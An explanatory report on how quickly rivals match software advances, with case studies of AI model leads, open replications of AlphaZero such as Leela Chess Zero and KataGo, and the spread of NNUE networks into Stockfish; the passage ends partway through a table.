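# How quickly rivals replicate software advances, and how long algorithmic leads last

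## What does it mean to replicate a software advance, and how is a lead measured?

On 12 September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. On several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) it scored higher than any earlier model. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reached several of the same scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the interval at about 4.3 months.

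How typical is that interval, and what makes it longer or shorter? These questions apply to any software that competing developers improve, such as chess engines, SAT solvers (programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true), the optimisation software that companies use for scheduling and planning, and AI models. A sudden jump in performance becomes a lasting advantage only if rivals need a long time to catch up. A developer can leap far ahead and be matched within a year, or can improve through small steps that no rival manages to replicate.

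How long rivals take to replicate an advance matters for the debate about AI takeoff, the hypothesised period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If one developer's systems improved abruptly and rivals needed years to catch up, that developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals combined. If rivals caught up within months, whether the developer gained such an advantage would depend largely on what it could do in that time.

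### Replicating, matching and surpassing

An algorithmic advance is a change in method, code or training recipe that gives better results from the same hardware. Replication means rebuilding a specific method or system closely enough to obtain its results. Matching means reaching the same performance, and surpassing means exceeding it, in both cases using any method.

A rival can surpass a model before anyone replicates it, as happened after OpenAI published the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies published by Rethink Priorities in 2022, counts a model as a replica only if it has the same architecture as the original, is trained from scratch, and performs within 2 per cent of the original on the same benchmarks. The first successful replica, Meta's OPT-175B, was published in May 2022, 23 months after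 GPT-3. The only other explicit attempt that Cottier knew of, by the volunteer collective EleutherAI, fell short. But DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, had produced a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, after only seven months. Using the first replica to mark the end of OpenAI's lead would therefore make the lead seem more than three times as long as it was.

Well-funded rivals rarely make exact copies. Before OPT-175B appeared, developers had produced nine models similar to GPT-3 through what Cottier calls incremental research, in which a developer makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better result. Developers can also match a rival without imitating it, by arriving at the same idea independently. Cottier doubts that this happened much with GPT-3. He estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another developer would have needed about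 six months to discover either a model of that ability or the scaling results behind it, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months.

Matching matters most for measuring advantage, because a rival with equally good software has ended the lead at that level, whether or not it knows how the leader got there. Replication is better evidence of how well the knowledge spreads.

### What rivals can learn

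How fast rivals follow depends partly on what they get to see. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), points out that openness is a matter of degree along several dimensions. For a rival who wants to catch up, the levels of disclosure run roughly as follows, from least to most useful:

1. the knowledge that the thing is possible
2. a description of the method, as in an ordinary research paper
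3. full details, including the data, the settings and the training infrastructure
4. the source code
5. the trained model itself, which a rival can run without knowing how to make one

Even just knowing that an advance exists helps a rival decide where to spend. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) guesses that knowing GPT-3 existed sped up the scaling of language models at Google and DeepMind by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He could not separate the effect of the GPT-3 paper from that of inside information or the excitement that followed. But the mechanism is plausible, because both laboratories already had the engineers, data and computers, and mainly lacked the conviction that much larger models would pay off. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up before GPT-3 appeared, but that it "did add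 an organizational push".

Rivals who had only a description of an advance had to do routine engineering to replicate it. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper but neither explained nor released the software it had used to train the model. Other researchers had to build an equivalent, and the chip company NVIDIA published one, Megatron-LM. Meta, AI21 Labs and several others then built on that code. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, thought that with NVIDIA's code and enough money, a teenager could do the same. Cottier judged that the code reduced the need for talent and probably saved time, but that rivals still had to pay most of the large computing bill.

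So the order of usefulness varies with the rival. In 2020, Google mainly lacked the knowledge that GPT-3 worked. A university group lacked the trained model, because it could not afford to follow even a complete recipe. This is why the distinction between open-weight and closed models matters so much. Anyone can download the trained parameters ("weights") of an open-weight model, such as R1. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as o1-preview, only through its developer's service, or not at all.

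### Leads and gaps

The frontier is the best performance any developer has shown at a given date. A lead is the time between a developer reaching a performance level and the first rival reaching it. The same two developers can therefore be two months apart at one level and ten months apart at another.

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, run their programs on the same test. A's score rises ten points every six months, and B's rises one point a month.

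| Date | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 40 | 38 |
| July 2030 | 50 | 44 |
| January 2031 (today) | 60 | 50 |
| November 2031 (forecast) | | 60 |

B now scores 50, as A did in July 2030. The backward-looking gap, which is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, is six months. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. B is ten points behind and gains one point a month, so this gap is ten months. Saying that B is six months behind is true, but it would badly mislead anyone who expected B to reach A's present level by July.

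More generally, if the follower is *d* points behind, the backward-looking gap is *d* divided by the leader's average speed over those *d* points. The forward-looking gap is *d* divided by the follower's speed from now on, so it is longer whenever the follower is slower than the leader was. If B sped up to 2.5 points a month, its forward-looking gap would be only four months.

Published figures are mostly backward-looking, because forward-looking ones require a forecast. *How far behind are open models* sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points. It measures the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open-weight model doing so, and assigns that interval to the later date. Assigning it to the earlier date would come closer to the forward-looking question, but would leave out the newest leads, which have not ended. The recent leads that remained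 would be those that rivals had matched quickly.

The two gaps can differ considerably. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. Its central forward-looking estimates are that Chinese developers will take about 8.6 to 11 months to match Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. These estimates extrapolate trend lines and count from Mythos Preview's release in April, so about three months had already passed when Moonshot announced K3.

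Past leads are uncertain too, because analysts disagree about what counts as catching up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the lead that began with o1-preview lasted 8.5 months, about twice the figure above. It uses a composite of several benchmarks, on which the original R1 still trailed and only DeepSeek's updated version of May 2025 closed the gap. Release dates also distort the measurements. By the paper's count, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, a delay longer than many of the leads people try to measure.

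### Elo and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A level of performance needs a scale. In chess it is Elo, on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A rating advantage of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, 200 points to 0.76 and 400 points to 0.91. The formula also converts scores into rating differences, so a program that takes 75 per cent of the points in a long match is about 191 Elo stronger than its opponent. Only the differences matter, because adding 500 to every rating would change no prediction. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, rates language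 models on the same kind of scale. Tunguz notes that its ratings reflect preferences in open-ended chat, not reasoning or coding.

Most AI benchmarks test models individually rather than against each other. Old models score near zero on new tests and new models score near 100 per cent on old ones, so no single test spans more than a few years. To try to get round this, the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (41, according to its *Overview*) into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles one used in educational testing to compare pupils who sat different papers. It uses the results of models that have taken several of the same tests to work out which tests are harder, and gives more credit for doing well on those.

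In Epoch AI's *Methodology* each model has a capability *C*, which is its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. A statistical procedure estimates all of them together so that they fit the observed results as well as possible, under the rule

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the same S-shaped curve as Elo's, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models near that point. If two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145.4, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59 per cent on the one with a slope of 0.08 and 72 per cent on the one with a slope of 0.21.

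The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and the scale has no maximum. The index can underrate specialised models and overrate models whose developers trained with the benchmarks in mind, which Epoch AI suspects is more common among open-weight models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the deeper objection that the spacing of the scale comes from modelling assumptions, much as with IQ, so a step from 130 to 140 need not be the same amount of ability as a step from 140 to 150. Gaps in months avoid this objection because stretching the scale does not change who passed a level first.

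### Why months and points can disagree

A gap in months and a gap in points can move in opposite directions because the frontier does not advance at a constant speed. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. At the slower pace, a rival six months behind trails by 3 points. If the frontier then moves to the faster pace and the rival cuts its lag to four months, it trails by nearly 5 points.

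The reverse happens when a leader stalls. Suppose developer A stays at 60 throughout 2031 while B keeps gaining a point a month. By October B scores 59, and the distance has shrunk from ten points to one. But A passed 59 in the middle of December 2030, so the backward-looking gap has grown from six months to more than nine. A customer choosing between the two programs would care about the one-point difference, while the time gap would matter to someone asking how long A went unmatched.

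Measurement error makes both figures uncertain. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier frontier model unless the earlier model is significantly better. It found an average lag of four months in early 2026 using that test. The lag is six months if the open-weight model's central estimate has to be higher than the earlier model's.

### Cheap copies and expensive training

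Economists call software a non-rival good because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Another copy also costs almost nothing. Bostrom adds that the originator of an idea may still have a temporary monopoly even when nothing is secret, because rivals need time and effort to understand and implement the idea. For a conventional program, the code is most of what a rival needs. An AI model's abilities, however, are in its parameters, which a developer obtains by running the code over vast amounts of data.

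The cost of that step depends on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates it at 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, and 3.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, which followed in December. DeepSeek's model scored 133 on the ECI and Meta's scored 129. The error ranges overlap, but DeepSeek got at least a comparable result with less than a tenth of the operations, presumably through better methods and data.

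An algorithmic advance can therefore spread for free but remain out of reach for anyone without the machines to use it. The volunteers who rebuilt DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero as Leela Chess Zero had a published method but still had to find the computers. Latecomers do pay less. Rethink Priorities estimates that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, while that for OPT-175B, two years later, cost $1.7 million, partly because a newer generation of chips was up to six times as efficient. Including preliminary experiments and failed attempts, the totals are about $49 million and $6 million. Running a finished model is far cheaper. Rethink Priorities estimates that a day's compute for BLOOM, a freely downloadable model of about GPT-3's size, costs $240, enough to generate 150 million words of English.

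## How long did open projects take to reproduce AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero?

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. On 5 December it posted a preprint on AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. Both programs started from the rules alone, unlike DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo, which beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016 and had learned partly from human games. DeepMind described the method in both papers but released neither the code nor the trained networks, so anyone who wanted such a program had to write the software and then train a network. Programmers had the first versions of the software running within days or weeks. Training took far longer, partly because they lacked hardware and partly because DeepMind had omitted a few settings from its papers.

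### How AlphaZero works

Conventional chess programs relied on an evaluation formula that people had written and tuned. Stockfish, an open-source program that won the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in 2016, searched about 70 million positions a second with such a formula. AlphaZero searched 80 thousand, according to Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, and used a neural network to pick out the ones worth searching. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value, which is its estimate of the game's result. Training improves the network in a loop:

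1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations, each of which follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined.
2. The network evaluates that new position, and the program averages the result into the value of every move that led there.
3. The program picks its move at random, favouring moves in proportion to how many simulations followed them.
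4. After the game, the program adjusts the network so that its values come closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities come closer to the shares of simulations that each move received.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The loop works because a search that looks ahead usually chooses better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to guess what the search would have concluded, and the next search then starts from better guesses. In symbols, training reduces

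(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters, where *z* is the game's result, *v* the network's value, *π* the shares of simulations and *p* the network's probabilities. AlphaGo Zero worked in much the same way, except that a new network had to win 55 per cent of its test games against the current one before it took over the self-play.

Most of the computing goes into generating games through self-play. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's own chips for neural networks) for self-play and 64 second-generation ones to adjust the network. The chess run produced 44 million games in nine hours. The self-play would have taken a single TPU about five years. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. In a 100-game match, the finished version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

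### The chess replication

Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, released Leela Chess Zero on 9 January 2018, 35 days after the AlphaZero preprint. He had a head start because he could build on Leela Zero, which the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto had written from the AlphaGo Zero paper. Linscott described his program as a port of Leela Zero in *Announcing lczero*, a thread on the TalkChess forum. The first version still had bugs in its system for collecting games from volunteers, and in a training game that Linscott posted to the same thread, White allowed checkmate on move eight. Linscott then trained a network on expert games to check the code for major errors before starting again from random play, as he explained in *LCZero is learning*.

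In TCEC, engines climb through divisions, and the best two meet in a 100-game superfinal.

| Date | Event | Time since the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2018 | First release of Leela Chess Zero | 35 days |
| April 2018 | Last place in the lowest division of Season 12 | 4 months |
| August 2018 | First place in the lowest division of Season 13 | 8 months |
| February 2019 | Loses the Season 14 superfinal to Stockfish, 49.5 to 50.5 | 14 months |
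| May 2019 | Wins the Season 15 superfinal against Stockfish, 53.5 to 46.5 | 17 months |

In April 2018 Leela lost 25 of its 28 games, and its only win came when the opposing program crashed. It became champion thirteen months later.

A score of 53.5 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 24 Elo. Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* gives the result as 14 wins, 79 draws and 7 losses, which implies a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly 31 Elo either way. Leela won the title, but because the margin of error is larger than the lead, the match alone does not establish that it was the stronger program. Leela won again in Season 17, in April 2020, shortly before Stockfish adopted a neural evaluation.

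Leela took seventeen months to beat the best conventional program. It is harder to say when it matched AlphaZero, because DeepMind never made AlphaZero available for a match and Stockfish had meanwhile improved. In *Alphazero news* (2018), a forum member called Laskos estimated from a match with varied openings that AlphaZero was 31 Elo ahead of Stockfish 8. He guessed that Stockfish 10 would have been about 60 Elo ahead of Stockfish 8. If he was right, Leela had probably passed the published AlphaZero by February 2019, when it narrowly lost the superfinal to a then-current version of Stockfish. The programs ran on different hardware, so this is only a rough comparison.

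### The missing constant

Each simulation has to choose which move to follow next. The program computes a score for every move and follows the highest, using a rule that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, writes out as

score = V + CPUCT × P × √(total simulations) / (1 + N)

*V* is the average value the search has found so far for positions reached through the move, *P* is the network's probability for the move, and *N* is the number of simulations that have followed it. The second term favours moves with a high network probability that the search has rarely explored. CPUCT sets the weight of that term.

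Suppose a position has two legal moves. The first has an average value of 0.60, a probability of 0.8 and 90 simulations, while the second has an average value of 0.50, a probability of 0.2 and 10 simulations. With CPUCT at 0.5, their scores are 0.64 and 0.59, so the next simulation follows the first move. With CPUCT at 1.5, their scores are 0.73 and 0.77, so it follows the second. If CPUCT is too low, the program misses good moves that looked poor at first. If it is too high, the program spreads its simulations over so many moves that it cannot look far ahead.

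DeepMind had tuned this setting automatically for AlphaGo Zero but had not published the result. The AlphaZero preprint said only that the search parameters were the same as AlphaGo Zero's unless otherwise specified, so Linscott began with the value from Leela Zero, which was meant for Go. The project then tried other values in a series of long training runs. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019), the developers came to think the value in the Test10 run was too low. They raised it to 5.0 for Test20, but that run "had never really worked", and they suspended it in November 2018. Test30 kept 5.0 but added a technique called policy sharpening to counteract it.

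DeepMind published the full AlphaZero paper on 6 December 2018, the date of Silver, Hubert and colleagues' announcement, *AlphaZero* (2018). Within about a day, the Leela developers had compared it with their own program and prepared a new version. Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) lists the differences they found. In AlphaZero, CPUCT, which controls how much the search explores, grows as the search proceeds. This was relevant to a known fault in Leela, which tended to settle on one move in long searches and never switch. AlphaZero's starting value was 2.5 on Leela's scale (2.4 in the later post), while Leela's playing program had long used 3.4.

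The paper and its pseudocode also settled some other details:

- AlphaZero chose moves at random only during the first 15 moves of a training game. Leela had done so throughout, and the developers blamed this for its weak endgames.
- AlphaZero treated any move that the search had not yet tried as lost. Leela had estimated a value from the preceding position.
- DeepMind trained each network on the last million games, and Leela on the last 500,000.

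After about ten days of experiments, Leela's developers concluded that "AlphaZero parameters are good" and that policy sharpening was bad, though they warned that changing settings mid-run made the results hard to interpret. The timing suggests that the paper helped a good deal. The developers said Leela's playing strength had not improved for almost six months before December, and the version that won in May used a network from Test40, a run that started after the paper came out. But that network also benefited from other changes and more training, so nobody can say how many months of delay the missing details caused.

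### Volunteers in place of a data centre

By 20 October 2017, a day after *Nature* published the AlphaGo Zero paper, Pascutto had rebuilt the network's design. He posted an estimate of how long training would take him to a mailing list for Go programmers, under the title *Zero performance* (2017). His graphics card needed 9.3 seconds to choose one self-play move, compared with 0.4 seconds for DeepMind. DeepMind had generated 29 million games for its strongest version, which at about 200 moves a game would take his card about 1,700 years. He expected 10 volunteers, who would cut that to 170 years, or with luck 80, who would cut it to about 20. He asked someone to tell him that he had missed a factor of 100. David, another programmer on the list, suggested a reduction by a factor of two, because DeepMind had used a network half the size for some of its comparisons.

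Pascutto published the program, Leela Zero. On 24 October, five days after the AlphaGo Zero paper came out, Isla (2017), in *Leela-zero project*, was already looking for participants on a Go forum. The project's page calls the program "a fairly faithful reimplementation" of AlphaGo Zero, but notes that the network weights are missing.

Volunteers supplied the computers. Each one downloads the latest network, has it play games against itself and uploads the games to a central server, which uses them to train a new network and sends that out. The machines can work separately because no game depends on any other. Leela Zero usually had more than 500 machines connected, far more than Pascutto had hoped for. It also started with a tiny network and enlarged it over time, so the early games took much less computation than his estimate assumed. Leela Chess Zero adopted the same approach.

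Projects that rely on volunteers can lose computing power when those volunteers lose interest, a risk that a laboratory using its own chips doesn't face. When Leela Chess Zero stopped improving in late 2018, the number of contributors fell. The developers decided to stop experimenting and train the best network they could before a tournament deadline. Results improved immediately, and contributors came back.

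### ELF OpenGo and KataGo

Facebook researchers released ELF OpenGo, with both the code and a trained network, on 2 May 2018 (Tian, *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*). That was about six and a half months after the AlphaGo Zero paper and five after the AlphaZero preprint. The network was a prototype from April. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that it won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. It also beat Leela Zero's network of 25 April by 980 games to 18, a difference of about 700 Elo. After six months, Leela Zero's volunteers were still far behind Facebook, which had its own data centre.

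Tian and colleagues also had trouble with missing details. Their comparison of training settings has a question mark for CPUCT in both of DeepMind's programs, and another for the "virtual loss", a setting that stops parallel searches from crowding onto the same move. They tested several values for CPUCT and settled on 1.5. They also could not reproduce their own prototype, because they had changed the code while it was training, so they had to train again from the start. The new run used 2,000 GPUs and lasted 16 days, and they estimated that the network was superhuman after nine. The final version was about 150 Elo stronger than the prototype.

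Volunteers on the rival Leela Zero project generated training games with Facebook's stronger ELF OpenGo networks, which Wu thinks probably sped up Leela Zero's learning. Leela Zero's last networks were much stronger than ELF's, although they were also twice as deep.

In February 2019 David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, published KataGo, which surpassed ELF OpenGo after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. He estimates that this took 1.4 GPU-years of computing, compared with 74 GPU-years for ELF OpenGo and 41 TPU-years for DeepMind's main Go run. The TPU figure isn't directly comparable because a TPU does more of this work than a GPU, but the KataGo and ELF figures are for the same type of chip. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF's final network when both ran the same number of simulations per move, a lead of 69 Elo, plus or minus 36.

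Wu estimated what each of his changes contributed by leaving it out of a shorter training run:

| Change | How many times longer training takes without it |
|---|---|
| Search deeply on some moves and quickly on the rest, so that more games finish | 1.37 |
| Force some simulations onto unlikely moves, then remove the wasted ones from the training data | 1.25 |
| Let the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 |
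| Train the network to predict the opponent's reply as well | 1.30 |
| Train it to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board | 1.65 |
| Give it some Go-specific facts and shortcuts | 1.55 |

Multiplied together, these gains come to about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects that the shorter runs understate the gains, because several of the techniques were still becoming more useful when he stopped them. He attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in engineering, which he could not test without thousands of chips. The first four changes, which would also work in other games, together account for a factor of about 3.6.

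Computing power still mattered at the top level of play, despite KataGo's efficiency. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes KataGo as the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. By then, its developers had used more than 15,000 GPU-days (about 41 GPU-years) on training, roughly 30 times as much as in KataGo's original run.

### Writing the code and training the network

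| Project | Time from DeepMind's paper to public code | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 5 days | Over three years, on volunteers' machines |
| Leela Chess Zero | 35 days | 16 months from first release to beating Stockfish |
| ELF OpenGo | 6.5 months (with a trained network) | 16 days for the main run |
| KataGo | 16 months | 19 days |

KataGo's 16 months mostly reflect when Wu chose to publish, since he was improving on the earlier replications and had no reason to hurry. For the other projects, the date of the first public code understates how long the programming took. Wu notes that bugs slowed the first 10 to 15 per cent of Leela Zero's run, and Leela Chess Zero's developers were still correcting their program a year after its release.

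ELF OpenGo is the better example of what replication required when hardware was plentiful. Facebook needed more than six months to get from DeepMind's paper to a release, although a full training run took only about two weeks. The team also had to build a system that could coordinate 2,000 chips, find workable settings and fix faults that appeared only at scale.

The volunteers had too little hardware to try many settings quickly, and because they didn't know DeepMind's settings, they wasted some of that hardware on bad ones. DeepMind's entire chess run took nine hours, so DeepMind would have lost a day at most to a bad value of CPUCT. Leela's developers could need weeks or months to discover the same mistake.

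## How did neural-network evaluation spread to Stockfish and other chess engines?

Leela Chess Zero's network, like AlphaZero's, was so large that it needed a graphics processor to run at a useful speed. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers adopted a neural network small enough for an ordinary processor. The design came from Japan, where programmers had been using it in shogi engines since 2018. Other chess engines followed Stockfish, and by the end of the year half the engines in TCEC's top division used the same kind of network.

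### A network that is cheap to update

A chess program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it stops some moves ahead and uses an evaluation function to score how well each side stands. Stockfish's original function combined concepts that experts had defined by hand, such as king safety.

Stockfish uses an alpha-beta search, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level. If it then finds that a second move lets the opponent win a knight, it can ignore the opponent's other replies, because the second move is already worse than the first. Each result determines where the search goes next, so the program evaluates positions one at a time. A graphics processor is badly suited to this because it gets its speed from handling many positions at once.

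Yu Nasu (2018), in *EUNN*, designed a neural network for this kind of search. The best shogi programs at the time stored a weight for each arrangement of three pieces and added up the weights of the arrangements on the board. This was fast, but unlike a neural network, it could not account for an arrangement that helps in one situation and is useless in another. Nasu needed a network that ran as fast as the simple sum. He called the result an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE (the initials reversed).

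In the chess version, each input is 1 if a statement such as "White's king is on g1 and a black knight is on f4" is true, and 0 if it is false. For each of the king's 64 possible squares, there are inputs for 10 kinds of non-king piece on 64 squares, plus one unused input, for a total of 64 × (64 × 10 + 1) = 41,024. The network has one such set of inputs for each king. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*, the first layer turns each set into 256 numbers, using 10.5 million weights.

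Almost all of the inputs are 0. A chess position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so at most 30 inputs in each set are 1. Each input has its own column of 256 weights, and the layer's output is the sum of the columns whose inputs are 1, plus a constant. After a move, the program corrects the old sums:

new sums = old sums − columns of inputs that became 0 + columns of inputs that became 1

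If a knight moves without capturing, one input in each set becomes 0 and another becomes 1. The program therefore processes four columns of weights, which takes 1,024 additions and subtractions. It never writes out the lists of 41,024 inputs, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021). A king move takes more work because every input in that king's set depends on the king's square, so the program has to add up the set again. The remaining layers have only about 17,000 weights in total.

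Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that, with the network, Stockfish examined more than 50 million positions a second, half as many as before but 500 times as many as Leela. In return, it judged each position better. NNUE only evaluates positions and doesn't propose moves as AlphaZero's network does, so Stockfish kept its existing rules for deciding which lines to search.

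NNUE also took much less computation to train than AlphaZero. Stockfish's developers trained their network on millions of positions that a conventional engine had already evaluated by searching several moves ahead, whereas AlphaZero started from random play. The network learned to estimate what such a search would find without running it. One person or a small group could train a good network within days.

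### Two years in shogi

Nasu's paper is dated 28 April 2018, shortly before the World Computer Shogi Championship, where the first program with an NNUE network was due to play. He promised to release the source code, which extended the open-source shogi engine YaneuraOu. In June 2019 YaneuraOu's author, Motohiro Isozaki, predicted that NNUE could make Stockfish about 100 Elo stronger. The same year Hisayori Noda, who programs under the name Nodchip, built NNUE into Stockfish 10 as a proof of concept.

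The idea attracted wide attention in chess only after 31 May 2020, when Henk Drost announced the project on the TalkChess forum. Volunteers trained and tested successive networks through June and July. Stockfish's developers merged the code on 6 August, 67 days after Drost's post, and released Stockfish 12 on 2 September.

NNUE took 27 months to get from Nasu's paper into Stockfish, and 25 of those months passed before Drost's announcement. By contrast, Linscott released the first version of Leela Chess Zero 35 days after the AlphaZero preprint, although AlphaZero took far more resources to replicate. Technical difficulty therefore does not explain NNUE's delay, which more likely arose because few chess programmers followed computer shogi. Nasu's paper is in Japanese apart from its abstract and contains no experiments, whereas AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish itself and DeepMind had published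 the score. Some chess enthusiasts heard of NNUE when Isozaki's prediction reached Reddit in August 2019, but they had little evidence that it would work in chess.

The chess version was a direct port from shogi. The unused input mentioned above is left over from a shogi rule that lets players return captured pieces to the board. The program also rotated the board to represent a position from the other side, which suits shogi, but a mirror image would have suited chess better.

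### Ninety-three Elo or 130?

Before the merge, the developers played Stockfish with the network against Stockfish with the old evaluation. Stockfish's announcement of 6 August gives the result of 60,000 fast games, in which each side had ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. The new version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. Counting draws as half a point,

score = (24,193 + 27,264 / 2) / 60,000 = 0.630

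Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference gives

difference = 400 × log₁₀(0.630 / 0.370) ≈ 93 Elo

with a margin of error of 2.1 either way. In a second test of 40,000 games, with twice the time and eight processor threads, the lead was 89 Elo. Isozaki's prediction had been close.

A 600-game tournament run by Chess.com did not show such a gain. Leela finished narrowly first, an early Stockfish with NNUE second and Stockfish 11 third, and Copeland called the three nearly indistinguishable. A true lead of 90 Elo over Stockfish 11 should have been visible in that many games, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The networks were still improving quickly, and Stockfish's developers warned that the gain depended somewhat on hardware. A gain over a nearly identical program may also shrink against other opponents.

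*Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* (Doggers) gives a larger figure because it compares Stockfish 12 with Stockfish 11, whereas the 60,000 games compared two evaluation functions within the same version of the program. The 130 Elo therefore includes everything else the developers had improved since the previous release, as well as their work on NNUE after the merge. In August they began using the network only when material was fairly even, and the faster handwritten function otherwise, which gained about 20 Elo according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Stockfish's release post credits both the network and the retuning of the whole engine. The developers removed the handwritten function altogether in July 2023.

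Stockfish's developers rated Stockfish 11, which had no neural network, 150 Elo above the version that lost to AlphaZero. AlphaZero had won that match by about 100 Elo. If these figures are comparable, Stockfish had already passed the published AlphaZero before it adopted NNUE.

### Komodo and the other engines

Igel was the first engine to play in TCEC with an NNUE, in a lower division of Season 19, which ran from August to October 2020. It won the division.

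Komodo, a commercial engine that had won three TCEC seasons, followed 88 days after the Stockfish merge. Larry Kaufman, one of its developers, announced a version called Dragon on 2 November. Kaufman (2020), in *Komodo 14.1 Release and Dragon Announcement*, says that his team took the idea from shogi but wrote its own code instead of using the existing NNUE code, and kept Komodo's search. The team trained the networks on Komodo's games and evaluations, using hundreds of computers to generate billions of positions. Kaufman expected a gain of 150 to 200 Elo, more than Stockfish had got, but conceded that Dragon was not yet equal to Stockfish in fast games. Copeland, in *Komodo Releases Powerful New 'Dragon' Chess Engine*, reports that Dragon finished fourth in its first event, behind Stockfish 12, Leelenstein and Leela.

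Stockfish's network would not have worked as well in Dragon as Dragon's own. In *Dragon by Komodo Chess*, Kaufman, posting as lkaufman (2020), reported loading a Stockfish network into Dragon. It lost to Dragon's own network by 244 Elo over 2,200 very fast games. He had not been sure that it would run properly, so incompatible software may explain part of the gap. A gap would also be expected if the developers had tuned Dragon's search to its own network's evaluations.

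TCEC Season 20 began on 30 November. Half of the eight engines in its Premier Division used NNUE, including Komodo and two newly promoted engines, Ethereal and rofChade. According to *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20*, Komodo gained the most Elo. It came third, after coming close to relegation in earlier seasons. Ethereal and rofChade finished in the bottom two, so NNUE was not enough to keep an engine in the top division.

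The TCEC organisers treated the NNUE code library as freely available, and programmers could easily fit it into another engine. *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* warns that engines could lose their identity if only their training data differed, and asks whether there should be separate prizes for engines without NNUE.

### Leela's data in Stockfish 14

The next large improvement to Stockfish's network came partly from its main rival, Leela, whose developers gave the Stockfish team billions of positions with Leela's evaluations. The team trained the network for Stockfish 14, released in July 2021, on these positions and billions more that Stockfish had evaluated. This was a form of distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one.

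The Stockfish 14 announcement says that being able to combine the data freely "was essential for the progress made". The new version won four times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 13. (A game pair is two games from the same opening, with the engines swapping colours.) But the developers had also made the network larger and let it specialise in different phases of the game, and they had a new training program that produced a good network in a couple of hours. Gary Linscott, the founder of Leela Chess Zero, was one of the two people who started that program. The announcement does not give separate figures for the gains from the data and the design.

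Stockfish benefited from what economists call a spillover, knowledge that helps another developer without payment. Volunteers had contributed years of computing to the network that produced Leela's evaluations, and Stockfish could now use what that network had learned without needing a graphics processor. In the TCEC superfinal that summer, Stockfish 14 beat Leela by 56 to 44.

### Stockfish's lead since 2020

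Stockfish has won every TCEC season since the middle of 2020, even though NNUE was available to everyone and most strong engines adopted it. The scores below are calculated from the wins, draws and losses in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

| Season | Superfinal opponent | Score | Lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
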